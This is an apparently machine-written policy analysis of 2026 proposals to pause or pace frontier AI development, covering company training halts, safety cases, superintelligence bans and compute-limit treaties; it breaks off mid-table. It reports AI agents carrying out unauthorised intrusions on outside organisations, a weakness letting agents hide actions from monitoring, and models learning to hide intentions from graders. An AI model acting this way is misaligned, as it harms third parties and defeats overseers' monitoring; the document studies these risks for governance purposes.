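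Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, maintains that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He means a halt to all AI development, which he fears would let authoritarian states build the technology first. He nevertheless announced a pause of one stage of development at Anthropic. Like a fixed pause, it has a minimum length, but it also has a condition for ending, which is only that Anthropic is satisfied.

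He calls six weeks substantial because only a few months usually separate the American companies from each other, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If the finished model arrives six weeks late and Chinese developers keep their pace, the delay uses up between 12% and 23% of that lead. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR, the testing group that first proposed company safety policies, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress on such tasks in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks in 2025.

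However, a delay to pretraining doesn't necessarily stop that progress. Anthropic can keep improving its algorithms until January, so Karnofsky's objection to partial pauses applies here too.

In February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, partly because a company that halted alone would fall behind. Investors didn't seem to fear that in November, when Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading. One day's trading is weak evidence, and the essay contained other news, but the rise doesn't suggest that a short, voluntary halt has to make investors lose confidence in a company.

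### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI proposed a more regular procedure on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A developer would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability makes AI models behave in ways that are hard to foresee, and a safety argument about them can't yet be as rigorous as one about an aircraft.

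Suppose Heron has finished pretraining and its developer wants to begin reinforcement learning. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the training team first argues that three kinds of safeguard are good enough:

- Alignment training should not reward Heron for cheating. People and AI agents check the practice tasks for flaws that would let it score well without doing the work.
- Containment should keep Heron inside its sandbox. Earlier versions of the model attack the sandbox to find weaknesses, and the developer stores records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
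- Monitoring should catch known kinds of misbehaviour while the run is under way.

A colleague then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, which the team has to answer. The colleague might point out that Heron's sandbox shares a file service with the office network. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the result, and each of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that undermines the argument, the developer has to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run. These details come from 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, which adds that OpenAI was already introducing the guidelines internally.

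The guidelines also say that developers should track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which this blocks a run. Automatic graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since the model might learn from the grades to hide its intentions, which would make monitoring less useful. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and public use. They also leave out pretraining, the stage that Anthropic later delayed.

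Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted. They also wanted outside experts to oversee the process. In OpenAI's version, auditors get enough access to check the safety case, but only company employees can block the training run.

One provision pauses a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. It might not have helped on 20 September, when a person started reviewing within three minutes but the run still went on for hours. The August rule, which requires staff to pause a run unless they can show that the alarm is false, fits that case better.

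Thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He would count any intent or attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. This is sensible because blocked attempts show what a model would do under weaker safeguards. He doubts that the whole list would be enough for much more capable systems, but thinks it would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice.

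By 18 November OpenAI had extended the idea beyond training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. The company's decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, so on that wording the group's review is optional.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could see that OpenAI hadn't released GPT-6.1 Astra, but they depended mostly on the companies' statements to know whether training had stopped. OpenAI didn't announce until 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. It also judged for itself that the repairs were good enough.

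Some independent evidence came from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, which had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the reviewers had not verified this.

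OpenAI said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Without that knowledge, a company can't tell whether its caution will lead rivals to slow down or just give them time to catch up.

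### Two readings of the halts

The halts make it hard to treat pausing and risk management as alternatives. OpenAI stopped training because it had found, through its risk management, that its safeguards were inadequate, and it used the stop to repair them. The stop kept the models from running in systems with known holes during the repairs, without which OpenAI would have restarted two weeks later with the same holes. But each halt involved only one company and part of its work, so the halts offer little evidence about the industry-wide moratorium that the 2023 letter asked for and Gasser opposed.

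On the favourable reading, the companies' internal risk management worked. They gave up valuable training time without an order from any authority, and each halt led to specific improvements. They also seem to have learnt something between halts. In August OpenAI was responding to an attack on another company, but in September it stopped far more of its work over a single query to a chatbot, and no incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November.

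The unfavourable reading is that the companies acted only after outsiders had been harmed. OpenAI did not monitor all its tool-using training runs until after a break-in at Hugging Face, and it has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Exame notes that the company had admitted it should have reacted sooner to containment failures. Thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who argues that a developer should guarantee it will not interfere with other people's systems before it trains at all, and that any difficulty in doing so is the developer's problem.

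This second reading fits the summer better, because an ordinary risk-management procedure, such as SaferAI's, would have required working containment and monitoring before the hacking tests began. The first fits September better, because the monitors caught the model quickly and OpenAI stopped before anyone had suffered serious harm, though the delay of two and a half hours weakens that reading.

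Neither reading makes the halts dependable, because each company can still change its own rules. Rodriguez also expects the commercial pressure to grow. Today a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If a rival could automate all its AI research, she argues, it might do several months of work in that time. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. Halts of 11 days or six weeks are therefore weak evidence that a company would accept one of six months, especially if its competitors kept going. Anthropic, for example, released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September stop began.

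In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. Thezvi wasn't sure that the case had merit. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The order would have applied only to OpenAI, but third parties, not the company, would have decided when the halt could end.

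## Proposals for a long moratorium or a ban on superintelligence

The order that Florida's attorney general requested would have halted one company's product. Since 2025, campaigners, researchers and two members of Congress have proposed halting every developer of frontier models, in one case for about ten years and in others until people know how to build superintelligence safely. These halts would last much longer than the six months proposed in the 2023 letter, so their supporters need better answers about how to enforce and end them.

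### The Statement on Superintelligence

Tens of thousands of people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the Statement on Superintelligence in late 2025. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both conditions.

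The first condition puts the burden of proof on developers. The second goes beyond safety, because the public could keep the ban to protect jobs from automation even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was controllable. But the signatories did not say how to measure either condition. If 80% of AI researchers were satisfied and 20% still expected a catastrophe, people could argue for years about whether that was a consensus. A worldwide ban would also need a way to gauge public opinion in countries without free elections.

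The Statement doesn't explain how to tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence. A company could support it and keep training larger models, on the grounds that the next one would still not be superintelligent.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced AI development" in the United States. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office justified the bill by citing AI companies' recent loss of control over their models and their earlier promises to stop.

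The pause would end once a new cabinet-level agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models, so it could end before anyone had made AI safer. The agency would then monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and enforce the ban. Anyone who tried to evade the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face a "corporate death penalty".

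*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence very broadly, as any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court could reasonably find that GPT-6 Astra already fits this definition, and the agency would then have to supervise its destruction. A much narrower alternative definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but nobody could safely confirm by experiment that a system meets it.

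Sanders and Casar announced the bill without releasing its full text, and it was unclear how much support it would get, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Casar promoted it again on 30 November.

### The draft agreement's limits on training

A national law can't bind developers abroad. The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and that a halt might have to last decades. Because a model's abilities are so hard to predict, they limit training compute instead:

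| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

Heron's pretraining would use 300 times the permitted amount of compute. Egret already exists, so its developer could keep selling it, but any new post-training run could use only about 0.1% of the compute that went into the model. Self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations could get exemptions.

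The upper limit is lower than the compute used to train some models already on the market in 2025. Scher and colleagues set it this low to allow for improvements in algorithms. *AI breakout time* also argues for a low limit, because existing models help researchers build the next ones, so the last steps towards a dangerous model go faster than the earlier ones. A higher limit leaves governments less time to stop a violator.

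The restrictions on research into training methods and AI chips are harder to enforce. Officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so such monitoring may be feasible, but it would seriously intrude on the lives of people who had done nothing wrong.

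### How inspectors would find and watch the chips

Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of a small unregistered cluster could hardly train a forbidden model. Countries would update the register every 90 days and get approval before moving chips. Broken chips would still count until officials had certified their destruction.

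Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to locate. New chips are easier to track because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

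Inside the data centres, inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check that nobody was training a forbidden model. Slow cables between the chips would also help, because training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections than inference (running a finished model). If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

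### Decisions, penalties and the end of the halt

An Executive Council, at first consisting of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. If it approved an inspection of a suspicious site, the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. This is an odd weakness in an agreement designed for countries that don't trust each other, although a veto would look suspicious and both countries would keep gathering their own intelligence.

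A violator could lose its AI chips and face sanctions or visa bans. As a last resort, member countries could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, including in countries that had never joined. Any such action would have to be proportionate, and members could not use it to annex territory. This threat is more credible against a small country than against China or the United States, where an attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

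The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. In the version published in 2026, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending it. Researchers would need a record of solving alignment problems over several years and an established consensus on which methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a closely monitored international project to continue development. Someone would still have to turn these suggestions into a test. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for the agreement today and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency.

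### Chips that can run models but not train them

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Three of them, Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday, summarise the plan in the Mint article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

Factories would stop making AI chips suited to training frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which limit the operations that training depends on. Some would have the weights of one approved model built into the circuits. Chips with built-in weights already exist, but they are less attractive to buyers while frontier models go out of date so quickly. A pause would largely remove that drawback.

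The older chips could still train models, so governments would have to register them, check how their owners used them and phase them out as replacements arrived. Fithian told Nautilus that companies declare such expensive equipment to the tax authorities, which leaves extensive records. The tools for checking what a chip is doing are still under development. He thinks they would be good enough to detect the violations that matter, because a violator would have to disguise work on the scale of training GPT-6 Astra, which probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months.

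AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a simpler stopgap for the period before new chips are ready. The US government could require companies to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers, which would stop them from using it for their own AI research.

The hardwired pause relies more on controlling supplies than on force. Governments could withhold ASML's machines, the German mirrors inside them, or refined rare earths from a country that refused to join. Fithian thinks this could slow a superpower considerably, but that a pause would be much harder to impose on a superpower than to reach by agreement. The working paper therefore assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can verify what the other is doing. How long the pause could last depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

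The plan does not fully protect against approved models that are already dangerous, because a model that can attack computer networks or do AI research can do so on an inference-only chip. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that limits on training matter less once dangerous systems exist, and that governments then have to control how people run them. The plan would probably have worked better before 2026, when models were weaker, but it had less political support then.

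### Rival states would continue

Many opponents of a moratorium, including Amodei, fear that authoritarian states would keep building AI while democracies stopped. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, accepts this objection to a national pause and compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. PauseAI therefore wants a treaty backed by sanctions and, in extreme cases, military intervention.

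Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that the incentives may be less hostile to cooperation. (He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first runs a 50% risk of human extinction. If its rival builds it first, the risk is 60%, and if both go slowly, it is 10%. To see what follows, suppose the country values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a shared world at 70 and extinction at 0. These four values are invented. Assuming the country wins if both rush, its expected results are:

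| | The rival rushes | The rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| The country rushes | 50 | 50 |
| The country goes slowly | 16 | 63 |

The country should match its rival's pace, whether fast or slow. If the rival has similar preferences, both can go slowly without sacrificing anything, as long as each trusts or can verify that the other is doing the same. Carlsmith cites 2022 work by the researcher Katja Grace on how this differs from an arms race. He also warns that assuming the other side will defect can cause it to do so.

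However, the result depends on how dangerous governments think rushing is. If a country thinks that rushing carries only a 5% risk of extinction, it values rushing at 95 and will rush whatever its rival does. Carlsmith concedes that one such government would be enough to undermine cooperation. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop.

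A short slowdown by the United States alone may shrink its lead over China less than critics fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from American models and reuse methods that American companies have already tested, so an American slowdown would deprive them of some of this help. This is a good argument for a modest slowdown but not for a unilateral ten-year halt, which would far outlast a 14-month lead. The objection that China would catch up therefore applies strongly to the Sanders–Casar pause if the new agency takes years to set up and no international agreement follows.

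### Less careful developers would catch up

A halt could let developers who care less about safety catch up with the leading companies. PauseAI notes that people worried about AI's risks founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that a long pause might leave many more companies at the same level. It considers this a fair objection to a halt with a fixed end date. The pause it proposes would last until developers could prove that their systems were safe, so a careless company that had caught up still couldn't build a dangerous system.

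That reply works only if governments keep to the condition. PauseAI itself expects a political compromise, which might well replace the condition with an end date. The objection applies more to the ten-year chip plan than to the draft agreement, because the plan's halt depends more on time than on proof of safety.

Openly published models make it easier to catch up with the frontier. *We need a hardware moratorium now* cites an index that puts them only about three months behind on average. It argues for restricting chip production because this would limit people who build on published weights as well as the companies that trained them. But a chip limit does little about a model that is already dangerous and available for download. The draft agreement can't recall such models either, so it limits further post-training.

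### The halt might never end

According to PauseAI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that fear of AI could grow until all AI development becomes taboo or illegal. Humanity would then permanently lose the benefits of AI and might face other dangers that AI could have helped it avoid. PauseAI replies that a treaty should state in advance when development may resume and should cover only the largest general models.

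Stating conditions for lifting a ban is better than stating none, but it doesn't guarantee that the ban will end. PauseAI's standard is "provably safe AI", which may be impossible to prove for a system that acts in a complicated world. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, a cautious minority of scientists or an unwilling public could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Signatories may see that as a strength, because the ban would last as long as many people had good reason for doubt.

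Scher and colleagues worry more about a halt ending too early. They think five years might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short, since experts disagree about how hard alignment is. A treaty could require a public vote every few years on whether to continue. That would make a ban less likely to become permanent through neglect, but it would also give tired or ambitious governments regular chances to leave.

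### People would wait longer for the benefits

A halt would delay the medicines and other benefits that better models might bring. Supporters of a halt say that people could keep using existing models. The draft agreement encourages specialised research in areas such as drug discovery, and Eichengreen and colleagues argue that countries would keep the economic benefits of running approved models.

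These exceptions reduce the harm from a halt but don't eliminate it, since a cure found in the twelfth year doesn't help someone who died of the disease in the seventh. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the people alive today would die because of a ten-year delay. If the halt reduces the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, it saves more of these people on average than die because of the delay. If it reduces the risk from 1% to 0.5%, it does more harm than good to people alive today, although someone who also counts future generations might still support it. Much of the disagreement about benefits is therefore about how large the danger is and how much a halt would reduce it.

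### A few governments would gain too much power

Carlsmith supports restraint, but he worries that an international regime could concentrate power and centralise AI development. Under the draft agreement, for example, two governments would control the council, and officials would monitor data centres and researchers around the world.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a serious answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but others would see it as accepting certain surveillance to prevent a speculative danger. Limits on what inspectors may collect would help whether or not superintelligence is near.

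### Hardware would improve in the meantime

Karnofsky's fear that progress would jump when a cap ended applies to any long halt during which chips keep improving. PauseAI quotes Nora Belrose's version of this objection and calls it a serious concern.

Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computing power a dollar could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after 10 years and 256 times as much after 20.

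The growth also makes a halt harder to enforce while it lasts. If chip prices followed this trend under the draft agreement, a secret project with $500,000 would become much more capable:

| Years into the halt | What $500,000 buys, measured in H100s | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 2 years |
| 5 | 64 | 6 months |
| 10 | 256 | 6.5 weeks |

A cluster as powerful as 16 H100s would cost about $31,000 after ten years. Many more people could afford one, so inspectors would have far more places to check.

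A cheat can't simply buy 16 times as much computing power if nobody makes better training chips and governments phase out the old ones. The draft agreement also restricts research into more efficient AI chips and allows the council to cap production. The hardwired pause leaves more room for chips to improve, because factories would continue making inference-only chips. Some advances in manufacturing would presumably carry over to training chips after the halt, but factories would need time to change production, so the jump in computing power would be slower.

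Better algorithms could have an even larger effect than better chips. Scher and colleagues cite a trend of threefold improvement a year. If it continued for ten years, the same hardware would be about 59,000 times as effective, and a two-year training run on 16 H100s would take 18 minutes. Extrapolating the trend that far is unwise, but even an improvement of 1.5 times a year gives a factor of 58, well above the 16 from hardware. Carlsmith notes that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than chips.

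*Agreements Have a Clock* examines a pause that would run from 2035, when models match top human experts, to 2040. The pause would hold only while each country had time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and growing chip stocks would shorten that time. PauseAI would address this by restricting hardware research too, and by keeping the halt in place until developers know how to use the better hardware safely. Governments could also raise the limits in steps instead of removing them all at once.

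### Whether risk management could replace a halt

Supporters of a moratorium think it would be needed even with better risk management. Suppose Heron's developer applies for permission to train a successor that might be superintelligent. The regulator would have to judge whether people could control a system with abilities that no earlier model had. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to align such a system, "including regulators or an international standards body". If they are right, a careful regulator would have to refuse every such application, so risk management would produce a moratorium.

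A less careful regulator might approve the model anyway. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think case-by-case regulation will fail because scientists and regulators can't reliably determine a model's future dangers. Common Dreams (2026) quotes their warning that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Their worry is plausible because each refusal might cost a company billions, which would put enormous pressure on the regulator to find a reason to approve the model. An explicit halt would spare officials from resisting that pressure over every new model.

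The argument is much weaker for more familiar risks. Testers can measure whether people get past Heron's biology filters, and a regulator can refuse a release if they do. Within a single country, Carlsmith would go further and make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the developer has met clear safety standards. He would require safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. A strict enough standard could lead to a halt without a separate moratorium.

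Critics of a long halt argue that researchers may need more capable models to learn how to control such models. Some problems, such as the difficulty of monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, appear only as models improve. Carlsmith also thinks AI models should do much of the alignment research because there are too few human researchers and they work too slowly. He disagrees with campaigners who would largely give up technical safety work to promote restraint.

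Scher and colleagues consider this plan an irresponsible gamble because early models might be too weak to solve the problem, while models strong enough to solve it might already be beyond control. They are right that a model's help is of little use if nobody can trust it. But the critics are also right that research on weaker models may never show that a much stronger one is safe. Researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models, so the first years of a halt need not waste much time.

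If researchers later needed stronger models, a halt would need exceptions. PauseAI's proposal would allow selected training runs if their safety could be assured, and Eichengreen and colleagues suggest "scientific preserves" for training-capable chips under international control. Someone would have to assess the risk of each experiment and decide what to allow. Carlsmith thinks countries would struggle to do this together without sharing their algorithms and other secrets. The officials running the moratorium would therefore need much of the risk management that its supporters consider inadequate today. However, they could start with smaller experiments and would not have to approve a commercial release.

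## The November 2026 proposals by Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that models might then improve too fast for people to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools that could slow that improvement. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but thezvi predicted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that many opponents would ignore this distinction.

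OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which later passed 1,300 signatures. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, find three claims in it: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be seriously risky, and having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. They support preparing now, with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be overblown. Someone who expects automated research in two years and someone who expects it in 20 can both want the option to slow down, which helps explain the number of signatures. But it also means the signatories might not agree on when to use that option.

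### Pacing as opposed to halting

In his September essay, Dario Amodei asked companies to begin slowing down. This pacing means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he wrote. A company can train its next model once the safety work is good enough, without waiting for a fixed date.

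Amodei gave two reasons for the change of pace. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as the ones in July, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

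His plan had three steps. First, companies would bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of these agreements are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

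Anthropic committed itself only to giving the evaluators access. They are supposed to examine both a company's finished models and how it trains them, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026).

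A speed limit on AI development requires a way to measure its speed. Discussing the September essay on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. In November, Amodei proposed a limit expressed in days, along with capability thresholds that an agency would set, while OpenAI proposed a score that companies already use in training.

### Heron under Amodei's five principles

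On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Some of its ideas had appeared earlier. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his call for mandatory testing, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. The outline has five principles, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes how each would work.

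Under the first principle, Heron's developer would have to assess the risks before training Heron, and again before its staff began using the model. Each assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security, and the company would also have to report serious incidents. The American state laws require most of their risk reporting only at release. But an assessment before training would be largely a forecast, because the developer could test only older models such as Egret.

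Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine Heron for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. If Heron posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, its use inside the company or its training. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the authorities would have to follow a clear procedure. This power to block is the strongest part of the outline. None of the three state laws contains such a power, and the European Commission's power mainly covers what companies sell. A legislature would still have to decide how much risk is unacceptable, which would determine the outcome of close cases.

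Embedded evaluators would work at every frontier company. They could notice, for example, that engineers were using Heron for work the law prohibited, which an outsider would be unlikely to learn from a published report.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, though it could use the model for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei doesn't object to routine help, such as a model writing code that filters training data. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

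Under the last principle, the authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model above a capability threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He suggests no values for the thresholds, which an agency would set. Mynavi News reports that the authorities could act when a model doesn't meet the standard, but it doesn't say who would bear the burden of proof when a test is inconclusive.

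### How much a waiting period would slow a company

A waiting period slows a company by less than its full length, because staff can keep using the previous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the previous model, Egret, lets researchers work twice as fast as they would without AI, and that the new model, Heron, would let them work three times as fast. They do as much in 90 days with Egret as they would in 60 days with Heron, so a 90-day wait sets them back 30 days. If Heron would instead make them 20 times as fast, they could do the same work in nine days, and the wait would set them back 81 days.

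| Research speed with Egret | Research speed with Heron | Setback from a 14-day wait | Setback from a 60-day wait | Setback from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 20 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule would therefore slow ordinary progress only a little but slow a sudden jump much more, which is when people most need time to study the new model. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

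Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The wait applies to every model that advances the frontier, starts when training ends and exempts safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that this is far shorter than the wait Amodei recommends requiring by law. He says that Anthropic may lengthen it, and that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

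Fourteen days is longer than the three days Apollo Research had for GPT-6 Astra, but it isn't long for studying an unfamiliar model. OpenAI needed 11 days in September just to find and repair holes in its own systems. Anthropic also describes its measures as experiments, so no outside agency can extend the wait if evaluators find something alarming near the end of it.

The legal version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by training a series of models, each slightly better than the last. An agency could prevent this by measuring the total improvement since the last wait. The exemption for safety work is harder to police, because such work can also make models more capable.

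The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic would lose control after six more generations of models. Six waits would then delay that by 84 days, even if no progress happened during any of them. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop.

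On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to a delay of 12 to 18 months. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt these longer waits without a guarantee that its competitors will do the same. His calculation is a good argument against the view that a 14-day wait would seriously slow development. But it counts only the delay, and a wait could also give evaluators time to find a reason to stop. An agency could then act on that reason under the proposed law, whereas the decision currently stays with Anthropic.

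Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would start the clock only when the company releases the model to the public. He reasons, as AdamYedidia (2026) summarises in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, that if a company isn't confident it can release a model safely, it certainly shouldn't let that model build its successor, which is the more dangerous use.

Patel's rule would give many more people a chance to study the model first. It would also immediately prevent Anthropic from using its new frontier models to work on successors, because the company has paused their general release until it gets better at detecting misuse. However, a company in a hurry might release a model early to start the waiting period sooner. A model that criminals could misuse might also be fairly safe in the hands of 50 engineers, so failing to meet the release standard isn't always a reason to forbid its use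 in research.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

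They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. This puts the burden of proof on the developer more clearly than Amodei's outline does. At the first threshold, the proof should mainly concern monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI has good reason to start there, since in its own tests, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

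If companies followed the second principle strictly, it would be a conditional pause with no maximum length. A developer that couldn't monitor its models well enough would have to stay below the threshold until it could. OpenAI suggests how to measure a threshold but names no authority, and InfoCom notes that it doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei does describe what an authority could stop, but not where the thresholds should be.

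### How perplexity works

OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Given part of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives the correct token a probability of one quarter each time, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

When the probabilities vary, perplexity depends on their geometric mean. For *N* tokens, with *p* standing for the probability given to each correct one:

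perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because the product is 1/16 and its square root is 1/4. A model that was always certain and right would have a perplexity of 1, but nobody expects that because most sentences have several reasonable continuations.

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He gives the logarithm of perplexity. The last two columns convert his figures, assuming natural logarithms, which are the usual choice:

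| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
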